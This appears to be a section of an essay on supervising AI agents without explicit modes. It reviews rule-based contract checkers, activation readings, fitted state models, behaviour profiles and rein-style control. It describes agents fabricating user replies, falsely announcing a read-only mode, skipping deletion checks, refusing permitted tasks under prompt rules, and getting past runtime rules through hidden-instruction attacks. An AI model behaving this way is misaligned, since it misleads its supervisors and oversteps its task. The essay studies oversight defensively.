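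These features and inconsistent behaviour don't depend on modes, so all five apply to agents unchanged. Indirect transitions are harder to apply because, although a harness can change mode without a command, the model has no official list of states to move between. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports a similar case in which an agent gets no reply from the user, invents one and carries on. We could call this an indirect transition, since the agent has gone from waiting to acting without a real command. But every tool result also changes the context, which changes the model's behaviour. If we count all these changes as indirect transitions, the term covers nearly every step of a job and no longer identifies the dangerous ones.

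### Four causes, and advice that only partly fits

Bredereke and Lankenau classify mode confusions by their causes. The user may have wrong knowledge of the machine, leave out something that matters for safety, fail to observe an event, or misapply a correct mental model.

One of the driver's confusions about the wheelchair came from a failure of observation. In a simulated case, the driver sees an obstacle at a safe distance, but the chair stops because of a closer one outside his field of view. He thinks he is in control, while the chair is in its avoidance mode. Bredereke and Lankenau suggest a light to show when this mode is on. The confusion also disappears if the driver knows about his blind spot, because he then expects the chair to stop for things he can't see.

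All four causes can affect an agent's supervisor. Wrong knowledge is close to unavoidable. Bredereke and Lankenau quote the computer scientist John Rushby, who blamed most reported surprises on automation "so poor that no plausible mental model can represent it accurately". Rushby was criticising particular designs, but his description fits any agent whose behaviour depends on everything in its context. Supervisors may also watch for the wrong things, because they must decide what matters before they know what the agent might do. A programmer who checks only for changed files will miss a command that sends files to a stranger.

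Their first recommendation is to make the machine deterministic, because users otherwise have to keep several possible outcomes in mind. For an agent, the obvious way to do this is to set the temperature, a number that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero. But *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on an economics exam, reports that OpenAI's interface rejects temperature settings for its reasoning models. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts the setting without an error but ignores it. A DeepSeek user who sets the temperature to zero may well believe that the model is in a deterministic mode that doesn't exist.

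Determinism alone wouldn't make an agent predictable anyway, because its behaviour would still depend on a context that its supervisor mostly hasn't read.

The recommendation makes more sense given how Bredereke and Lankenau propose to carry it out. They would have the machine signal each choice that the user could not have predicted. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions, each between two options. Its supervisor has to allow for more than a million possible sequences without signals, but only one if a signal follows every decision, even if the agent chose at random. Engineers would have to know in advance which choices need a signal. They would also have to check that people will notice the signals, which is another of the recommendations.

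Bredereke and Lankenau also advise engineers to document the machine's requirements explicitly and rigorously. A harness's written permission rules can meet this standard. They might even suit the method in Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002). This method describes the machine and the user's mental model as finite sets of states and transitions, then uses software to search for every scenario in which the two diverge. Nobody can write such a description of the language model itself, and testers can at most measure how often it behaves in a given way.

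### Asking the agent what mode it is in

A supervisor who can't look up an agent's mode can still ask the agent. Under American autopilot rules, the position of a selector switch doesn't count as a mode display, presumably because it shows what the pilot asked for and not what the machine is doing. An agent's description of itself could likewise reflect what it was asked to do and not what it is doing.

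Temperature makes a good test because the software stores its exact value. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes asking Google's Gemini to estimate its own temperature. Gemini denied having one when asked a simple question, but with more guidance it reasoned from its own responses and gave an accurate answer.

That answer may not have depended on the setting. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested four models by having them write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered high when asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting was. Three of the four also answered high more often after writing about a fictional creature than after writing about an elephant. Used as a temperature display, these answers would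 mostly show what the user had asked the model to write.

Supervisors usually care more about dispositions, such as whether an agent will misuse a tool. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, with a separate rate for each academic subject. A good prediction would identify the subjects in which the model did this most often. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

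| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, given the exact questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

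Asking a model about itself therefore had no overall advantage over asking it about AI agents in general. The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent, a bias that would make a display show "safe" too often.

Two agentic evaluations may be an exception to the averages. Models differed most in how their behaviour varied across situations on these two evaluations and one demographic-bias test, so these were the best places to look for self-knowledge. On the agentic evaluations, when models were given the exact questions, their predictions of their own behaviour had correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 with what they did, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 when they were asked about agents in general. These correlations are still too low to be useful. However, the models saw only the opening of a long interaction, so they may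 have predicted poorly because the task was hard to forecast rather than because they lacked self-knowledge.

Other studies also found such descriptions unreliable. In AgentHabit, models' descriptions of how they usually work matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 dimensions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' answers to questionnaires about four personality traits with the advice they gave in realistic scenarios. The questionnaire scores often did not predict which models would show more of a trait. Some mismatches may be reasonable, since a model that generally favours considering another person's view can still advise against doing so when that view is harmful.

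### Reports of internal states

All of these studies compare a model's statements with its behaviour. Other researchers change a model's activations and check whether it reports the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes strict criteria for counting such a report as introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) restates them as requiring that the report be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes. An altimeter stuck at 5,000 feet is accurate when the aircraft happens to be at that height, but its reading does not depend on the height. The criteria also exclude a model that works out its state by reading its own output, as Gemini seems to have done with its temperature.

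The evidence is mixed, as the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a causal link between changes to a model's activations and its reports. But in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer in every usable trial when asked whether anything had changed, so its answer carried no information. However, the model was less confident when the researchers had intervened, and its confidence separated real from sham interventions with a score of 0.647, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

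*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a larger gap between what a model does and what it reports. The researchers added a pain-like state to a model's activations, which changed its behaviour. They could still detect the state at the point where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in control conditions, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. This is worse for a supervisor than getting no answer, because the model may answer fluently while a state it doesn't report is affecting its actions.

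### If the agent announces a mode

An agent might write, "I am now in read-only review mode," even though its harness has no such mode and its editing tools still work. The supervisor may reasonably assume that software is blocking edits and stop checking for them. An agent can therefore give a supervisor a false belief about its modes even if the supervisor had never thought about modes before.

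However, a false announcement stays in the context, where it may influence the agent as an instruction would. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that a model's answers about its intentions predicted its behaviour substantially better than most of the studies above would suggest, as long as the answers were still visible in the same session. Nobody had told the model to act on them. If announcements work the same way, announcing a review mode could make the agent less likely to edit files, which would make the announcement partly true.

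The agent's announcement could also stop being true without warning, because the harness may drop it when compacting the conversation. Researchers do not seem to have tested announced modes directly. A simple experiment would count the edits made by agents that had announced a read-only mode and by agents whose announcement the tester had replaced with a neutral sentence. Deleting the announcement halfway through would show whether the effect depends on the text staying in the conversation. Even if the effect were strong, the agent would only have written itself an instructed mode, with no guarantee that it would hold.

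### Surprise without a lost mode

The aviation researchers Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson argued in 2001 that, even in cockpits, losing track of the mode doesn't fully explain automation surprises, which also come from gaps in pilots' knowledge of the task. They added that people tend to notice evidence that fits the mode they already believe is active.

A later experiment by Hourizi and Johnson, in *Designing To Support Awareness*, shows why displaying information may not be enough. They distinguish between information that is available, seen, attended to, and understood. Thirty postgraduate students flew a simulated A320 descent while air traffic control and a co-pilot kept them busy. Four times in each flight, the autopilot intervened and steered away from the intended path. The students were split into three groups of ten, so each group faced 40 interventions. The first group had only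 the normal display. For the second, the aircraft symbol throbbed during each intervention. For the third, the symbol first made a small movement in the opposite direction, as a cartoon character draws back before running.

| Warning | Noticed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 |
| Throbbing symbol | 25 | 3 |
| Movement in the opposite direction | 19 | 9 |

Both warnings significantly increased the number of interventions that students noticed. The differences in corrections were not statistically significant, and two students made seven of the nine corrections in the third group. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a meaningful signal helps people respond, but it does show that people can notice a change and still not correct it. With the throbbing symbol, students noticed 25 interventions but corrected only three. The Bangalore crew similarly named the mode correctly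 but did not recover.

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) compared two explanations of surprise by surveying 200 airline pilots about the last time they had wondered what the automation was doing. The first is complacency, in which pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. The second is sensemaking, in which people interpret events through their current understanding of the situation until something plainly doesn't fit, and then have to revise that understanding. De Boer and Dekker favour sensemaking, which attributes surprise to the complexity of the system and its context rather than to careless pilots.

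Pilots had about three surprises a year each, and about 90 percent of these did not put the aircraft into an undesired state. After the most recent one, 59 percent of pilots reported no change in their trust in the automation, although the complacency account predicts a considerable drop. In 89 percent of cases, the reporting pilot noticed the surprise without help from an alert or a colleague. Pilots could name several causes. Of the 315 they gave, only 38 were too much trust and only 25 were a lack of awareness of the situation.

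The survey is weaker evidence on causes than these figures suggest. Pilots named a system malfunction for 63 percent of the surprises. They named lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems far less often, though the sensemaking account predicts it as the main cause. De Boer and Dekker count the malfunction answers as further evidence of misunderstanding, because aircraft systems rarely fail. That is plausible, but their main support then comes from reinterpreting the pilots' reports. Pilots may also be reluctant to call themselves complacent, and they can't report a surprise they never noticed.

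Research on mode confusion has moved in a similar direction. In a 2023 paper from Leveson's group, *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues trace mode confusion to inaccurate mental models and look for the sources in people, software and organisations together.

Sensemaking suits agents better than mode confusion does, because it requires only an expectation and an event that doesn't fit. The programmer at the start of this section had an explanation for the agent's ten questions, and the eleventh deletion contradicted it. To predict that deletion, the programmer needed to know how the agent decides when to ask, which no mode display would have shown. But almost any surprise can count as a gap in someone's understanding, whereas mode confusion is a more specific claim that investigators can check against the machine's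 records.

The survey's reasoning about malfunctions doesn't apply to agents either. De Boer and Dekker could assume that the aircraft had probably done what its designers intended. If an agent deletes a file unexpectedly, the supervisor may have misunderstood how the agent works, or the agent may have made a mistake, and often no specification is precise enough to settle which. Supervisors may also miss more unexpected behavior than pilots do, because a pilot can see the aircraft turning the wrong way, while a programmer may not notice a deleted file for weeks.

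## What can do a mode's work when there is no mode?

A mode such as cruise control is useful in four ways. It lets people predict the car's behaviour, because the car will hold the stored speed until the driver intervenes. A dashboard light can display the mode, and engineers can verify it by checking the software against its specification. The mode also divides responsibility, since the machine works the throttle while the driver steers and watches the road.

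*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) distinguishes between who is assigned a task, who is responsible for its outcome, and who has the authority to change how it is done. For example, a car may be assigned to control its speed while the driver remains responsible for it. Splitting assignment from responsibility creates extra work, such as monitoring and coordination, and the driver can tell from the mode which of this work is theirs.

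An invented case shows how well other arrangements could do these jobs for an agent. A company asks an agent to tidy up its customer database. At step 30, the agent finds two customers called Maria Lopez with the same date of birth, looks up both records, wrongly concludes that they belong to one person, and merges the records. It also deletes unused tables, first checking whether any program still needs each one. At step 60, it reads an old note from a former employee saying that tables whose names start with "temp" can be deleted. From then on, it mostly skips the check. At step 140, it deletes a table called temp_invoices, which the billing department uses every night.

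The supervisor would have wanted a warning about the wrong merge, the change of habit and the lost table, even though no mode changed.

### Limits outside the model

A mode can be defined by what it guarantees, without describing how it works internally. *Structuring Specifications with Modes* (Iliasov, Dotti and Romanovsky) defines a mode as a pair, A/G. The assumption A is a statement about the current situation, and the guarantee G limits how the situation may change next. For the database, one mode could pair "there is no backup" with "no table disappears", and another could pair "there is a backup" with "any table that disappears is in the backup".

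Iliasov and colleagues require the modes' assumptions to be mutually exclusive and together cover every permitted state, so the system is always in exactly one mode. When engineers replace a mode with a more detailed version, the new version must not assume more or guarantee less than the original. Theorem-proving software can then help show that a formal model of the system meets these guarantees.

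A harness can check each action a language model proposes against such a guarantee before carrying it out, although nobody can prove the guarantee for the model itself. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that does this. One of the paper's example rules allows refunds only after an approval and only up to $42. If the agent proposes a refund of $50, the software rejects the call and returns the reason to the model. ContrAgent turns every rule into a small state machine, which might record whether approval has been given, so the checker has definite states even though the model does not.

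Each rule separates its assumption from its guarantee. A rule about refunds might assume that a company service supplies valid information about the authorised limit, and guarantee that the agent stays within that limit. ContrAgent reports a failed assumption if the service fails, and a broken guarantee if the agent exceeds a valid limit. The supervisor then knows whether to look for the fault in the agent or in its surroundings.

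Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on simulated customer-service work in seven domains, with 40 tasks in each. The company's procedure permitted some tasks and forbade others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
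| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted tasks, and the second model was far stricter. When a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ran the agent, the prompt blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent. The gap could be smaller for today's best models, which might follow the prompt much better. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

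A more important limit is that the benchmark came with an explicit procedure, which the researchers converted into rules. The result shows that software can enforce a good procedure, but few companies have one for a task like "tidy up the database".

Another test used recorded runs in which attackers had hidden instructions in emails and other material that agents read. Rules written without knowledge of the attacks would have cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 percent across 22 models. Of the attacks that still got through, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only changed the agent's reply. In the other 18 percent, the agent made a harmful call using values that were legitimate in themselves.

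People can also use the same rules to score finished runs, but someone still has to decide which rules matter, because a broken rule isn't always important. In one set of customer-service tests, 97 to 99 percent of Claude 3.7's otherwise successful runs broke a rule against messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) separates hard limits from soft ones and tolerates a breach of a soft limit if the agent recovers within a set window. In a database, locking a table for a minute might break a soft limit, while deleting a table that is in use would break a hard one.

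Writing good rules is harder than enforcing them. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) write each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the software checks with the user. They tested rules for a simulated household robot on ten kinds of hazard. The robot carried out up to 79 percent of the hazardous tasks of a given kind without the rules and none with them, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. However, Wang and colleagues had written the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks.

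AgentSpec's expert rules did much worse in a later test. In *AutoSpec*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the rules on their own recordings, and the rules missed 35 of 52 unsafe household runs. For agents that write and run code, they caught 37 of 38 unsafe runs but also flagged 31 safe ones.

Ma and colleagues then had software revise the rules, using runs that people had labelled safe or unsafe. On household tasks held back from the revision, the new rules caught 89 percent of unsafe runs, and 80 percent of their alarms were correct. Ma and colleagues also report 94 and 93 percent, but those figures cover all 52 unsafe runs in the collection, so they apparently include runs used to revise the rules.

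One of their example rules blocks destructive commands unless the target is a temporary file. The exception prevents many false alarms, but a similar exception for tables would have let the agent delete temp_invoices. A better rule would require a check for current use before every deletion. It would have saved the table at step 140, and a series of blocked calls after step 60 would have alerted the supervisor to the change of habit. But this rule would have allowed the wrong merge, because merging duplicates was part of the job and the agent had looked up both records first.

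Rules of this kind are the easiest replacement for modes to verify. Software can test whether two rules conflict, and checking the same recorded run against the rules always gives the same result. Rules can also settle questions of authority in advance. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract for a company's agent specifies what authority the caller has and which outcomes are acceptable, including handing the case to a person. Limits that change often can go in a separate document with its own version number. A supervisor can display all of this and know which actions are impossible, but still has to guess what the agent will do within the rules.

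### A point between corners

Iliasov and colleagues assume that a system is in only one mode at a time. In *The dynamics of belief*, Beggs and Tucker (2022) let a system belong to several modes at once, each to some degree. They draw the basic modes as the corners of a figure, which is a line for two modes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. The system's current state is a point in the figure.

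To place the point, they give each mode a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. If φᵢ(s) is the weight of mode i in state s, and eᵢ is that mode's corner, then the point is

φ(s) = φ₁(s)e₁ + φ₂(s)e₂ + … + φₙ(s)eₙ

With weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the point lies on the edge between the first two corners, nearer the first. Edges and interiors count as modes too, so a triangle has seven modes and a tetrahedron has 15. *A model of systems with modes and mode transitions* (2021) describes an earlier version of the scheme, in which a measurement in the overlap between two modes' regions becomes a point on the line between their corners.

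Beggs and Tucker give the example of a system that monitors an offender's blood alcohol and distance from home. It scores each from 0 to 1. A score up to 0.25 is clearly fine, and a score of 0.75 or more is clearly a problem. In between, the system can warn the offender, who can stop drinking or go home before anyone intervenes. Changes in these scores can show that a change of mode is coming, while an ordinary mode display mostly reports it after it has happened.

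The threshold for acting can also change without redrawing the figure. For example, a hospital admits a patient when the weight for "admit" reaches 0.8 on a quiet day and 0.95 on a busy one. A changing threshold suits the gradual agent described earlier, whose contexts did not sort naturally into groups. Its four contexts could be points along a line, with the threshold set according to the stakes.

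Beggs and Tucker add a second reading that shows how well the evidence supports the list of modes as a whole. In their illustration, a reading of 95 percent gives reasonable confidence in the point's position, 85 percent is a cause for concern, and 65 percent means the position may be misleading. The Assistant Axis has no such reading, but an agent's display would need a similar one, because an agent can always do something that fits none of the corners.

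For the database agent, the corners could be "checks first", "asks the supervisor" and "acts at once", but the weights are hard to find. In Beggs and Tucker's scheme, the display shows the numbers the system uses to make its decisions. A language model doesn't calculate a weight for "acts at once" and then use it to decide what to do.

Researchers could try to estimate the weights from the model's activations. If steering along a direction makes an agent skip its checks, that direction is probably related to checking. But something else may normally determine whether the agent checks, and weights estimated from several directions won't necessarily add up to 1.

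The readings for test awareness described earlier were not very reliable, and even a much better reading could produce mainly false alarms when careless steps are rare. Suppose 10 steps in 1,000 are careless, and a reading detects 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the careful steps. It will flag 9 careless steps and about 50 careful ones, so only about 15 percent of its alarms will be correct.

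A lasting change of habit is easier to detect. If the display raises an alarm only when at least three of the last five steps are flagged, it will raise one for 99 percent of careless stretches and about 0.1 percent of careful ones. This calculation assumes that errors at neighbouring steps are independent, which is optimistic because those steps share nearly all their context.

In the database case, a good reading would have moved towards "acts at once" soon after step 60, giving the supervisor up to 80 steps to intervene. At step 30, it would have stayed near "checks first" and falsely reassured the supervisor, because the agent did check but drew the wrong conclusion.

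A company that runs an open-weight model can compute the reading itself, but one that uses a closed model over the internet depends on the developer to compute it and pass it on. If the developer sees a warning and the customer doesn't, the customer may be responsible for a job it lacks the information to supervise.

### Regimes found in the records

Researchers can look for regimes in records of what an agent has done instead of choosing the corners in advance. A hidden Markov model assumes that a system is always in one of K unseen states. Each state has its own probabilities for what the system does and fixed probabilities of moving to another state. Software estimates these probabilities from past records, then uses them to work out which state the system is probably in now.

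Suppose the database agent has a careful state, in which it skips the check before 5 percent of deletions, and a hasty state, in which it skips 80 percent. The supervisor starts by assigning a 1 percent probability to the hasty state. An unchecked deletion is 16 times as likely in the hasty state, so each one multiplies the odds of that state by 16. If we ignore switches between states, the probability rises to 14 percent after one unchecked deletion, 72 percent after two in a row and 98 percent after three. The supervisor would have detected the change of habit long before step 140 using only the list of tool calls.

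But the number of states depends on the records and the task. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) describes hidden Markov models of how reliably language models succeed at tasks. The researchers chose the number of states by how well each version predicted later results. The best number for Claude was three on reasoning and one on coding. For OpenAI's model, it was one on reasoning and more than one on coding. The researchers warn against treating these as the true numbers of states.

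Other researchers fit regimes to activations. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes a model's reasoning as smooth drift within a regime and sudden jumps between regimes. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) treats each sentence of reasoning as one step and looks for hidden states that last several steps and govern how the activations change. Such a state would be a good candidate for an undesigned mode. However, software set to find three regimes will divide even steady drift into three, so the regimes need to predict new records better than a description without them.

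In a more practical study, *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) fitted states to agents' actions, using 12 public collections of recorded runs of tasks including coding, web browsing and customer service. They replaced each message with a short label, such as "search" or "edit", and treated all moments with the same latest label as one state. They then counted how often each label followed each state. The resulting state machines had 7 to 43 states.

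Across five collections, knowing the state reduced uncertainty about the next label from 2.44 bits to 0.93, equivalent to going from about 5.4 equally likely options to 1.9. A method that also included as many as seven previous labels reduced it to 0.73 bits, or about 1.7 options. Most of the useful information about the next action therefore comes from the latest one.

These states are very different from modes, though. There is one for each label plus one for the start, so a researcher who splits "edit" into "edit code" and "edit notes" adds a state without learning anything about the agent. An aircraft can stay in one mode for an hour, but the agent changes state whenever it switches to a different kind of action.

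Cho and colleagues also used the machines to predict whether a run had failed, based on which states it visited and how unusual its transitions were. On one set of customer-service tasks, their method scored 0.94 at ranking failed runs above successful ones, where guessing would score 0.5. For the coding agent SWE-agent, it scored about 0.80.

Those predictions used complete runs, but a supervisor needs a warning while the agent is still working. A simpler monitor flagged SWE-agent runs about a third of the way through, on average. Of the flagged runs, 85.9 percent went on to fail, only slightly more than the 84.3 percent failure rate across all runs. On a measure that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, the monitor scored 0.904, slightly worse than the 0.914 that flagging every run would have scored.

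The machines seem to describe the harness and the task more than the model. Machines built separately for each of four models shared a core of 80 to 92 percent of their transitions. A single machine built from all four models' runs could also reproduce the runs of each, but this is weaker evidence because those runs went into building it. If the machines do mostly describe the harness and the task, a supervisor could learn one machine and keep using it after switching models. But a description that makes four models look alike may also miss differences the supervisor worries about.

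In the database case, two deletions in a row would have looked unusual if earlier runs had nearly always included a check between deletions. But temp_invoices would have had the same label as any other deleted table, and two look-ups followed by a merge would have looked normal.

A fitted state is easy to display, and researchers can test it on new runs, but it may become outdated if the model or tools change. It also can't be used to determine who is responsible, because it summarises past behaviour and no engineer has promised what the agent will do in that state.

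### A profile of behaviour

A profile lists how often an agent behaves in certain ways in each of many kinds of context, without identifying the agent's current state. Whole Trait Theory similarly describes a person's trait as a distribution of their behavior from moment to moment.

In a small example from the ContrAgent tests, the Gemini agent blocked the following shares of forbidden tasks in each domain without the procedure or any enforcement.

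| Domain | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|
| Bank | 65% |
| Vehicle licensing | 60% |
| Healthcare | 48% |
| Library | 25% |
| Online market | 20% |
| University | 8% |
| Hotel | 0% |

A hotel manager who knew only the average, 32 percent, would have badly overestimated the agent. Xiao and colleagues also found that the same agent blocked 79 percent of forbidden tasks when the procedure had few conditions and none when it had ten or more. These figures come from small samples and describe only one older model, but they are more useful to a supervisor than an average.

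To predict an overall rate, a supervisor also needs to know how common each context will be. If w(c) is the share of jobs in context c, and P(b | c) is the probability of behaviour b in that context, the overall rate is

P(b) = Σ w(c) P(b | c)

Suppose the database agent makes an unchecked deletion in 1 percent of ordinary jobs and 30 percent of jobs where it reads a note that encourages deletion. The overall rate is about 2.5 percent if 5 percent of the test jobs contain such a note, but 12.6 percent in a company where 40 percent of jobs contain one. The agent is the same in both places, so a single published rate would mislead the company.

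Testers can verify a profile by repeating the runs, but checking for rare behaviour takes many repetitions. If they see no unchecked deletions in 300 independent runs, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. They would need about 30,000 runs for each kind of context to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and they might have to start again when the developer updates the model.

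A profile could have warned the company about old notes before the agent started work, if the testers had included some in their tests. It could also have warned about wrong merges, which the previous methods all missed. If testers had found that the agent wrongly merges 2 percent of pairs with the same name and date of birth, a company with 500 such pairs could expect about ten mistakes. The company wouldn't know that Maria Lopez was one of them, but it would know to review those merges.

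Displaying a profile can help divide responsibility between the developer and the company using the agent, because the developer can vouch for the rates in the contexts it tested, and the company can see when it is using the agent outside them. But a supervisor can't tell from the profile what the agent is doing now.

### Tight rein, loose rein

A supervisor can also manage without a mode by staying involved in the work and varying how closely they direct it. The best-known precedent is a NASA report, *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003), which compares an automated vehicle to a horse. A rider with a tight rein directs the horse closely. With a loose rein, the horse does more of the work, but the rider stays in contact with it and can tighten the rein at any time.

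Engineers later built versions of this idea with steering wheels and control sticks that push back, so drivers can continuously feel what the automation is doing instead of having to read and remember a mode name. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) describes the boundaries between levels of shared control as fluid.

Even this precedent has some modes, because engineers also divided the range into a tight rein, a loose rein and a secured rein. Flemisch and colleagues warn that users can tell only a limited number of modes apart and that too many can cause dangerous confusion. People seem to need a few named positions even where control can vary continuously.

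Steering is also easier to share than most of an agent's work, because two steering commands can be blended. In the simplest case,

steering angle = (1 − λ) × driver's angle + λ × automation's angle

where λ is the automation's share. If the driver turns the wheel to 10 degrees, the automation calls for 0, and λ is 0.3, the car steers at 7 degrees. There is no equivalent for a table that the agent wants to delete and the supervisor wants to keep.

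The amount of work an agent may do before a person looks at it can vary almost continuously. With a low limit, the database agent might propose five changes at a time. With a high one, it might make 5,000 reversible changes and then show a summary. The supervisor could lower the limit for tables that hold payments and raise it for obvious test data. The harness could also lower it automatically when an activation reading or a fitted model suggested that the agent's habits had changed. But if the harness later raised the limit without being told to, the supervisor could miss the change, as pilots miss indirect mode transitions.

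Software can enforce and display the length of the rein, a numerical limit on how much the agent may do between reviews. This limits the damage the agent can do before the next review, but it doesn't predict what the agent will propose. Its usefulness also depends on the quality of the reviews. Flemisch and colleagues argue that capability, authority, control and responsibility must be consistent with one another. A supervisor who has to approve 200 deletions in a minute has authority over them and may be blamed for them, but has little real control.

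If the agent had needed approval before acting, it would have proposed merging the two records first. The supervisor might have stopped the merge if the proposal showed the two different addresses, but probably wouldn't have if it showed only the matching names and birthdays. The supervisor would also have reviewed the deletion of temp_invoices, but might have approved it because of the table's name unless the proposal showed that the billing department still used it.
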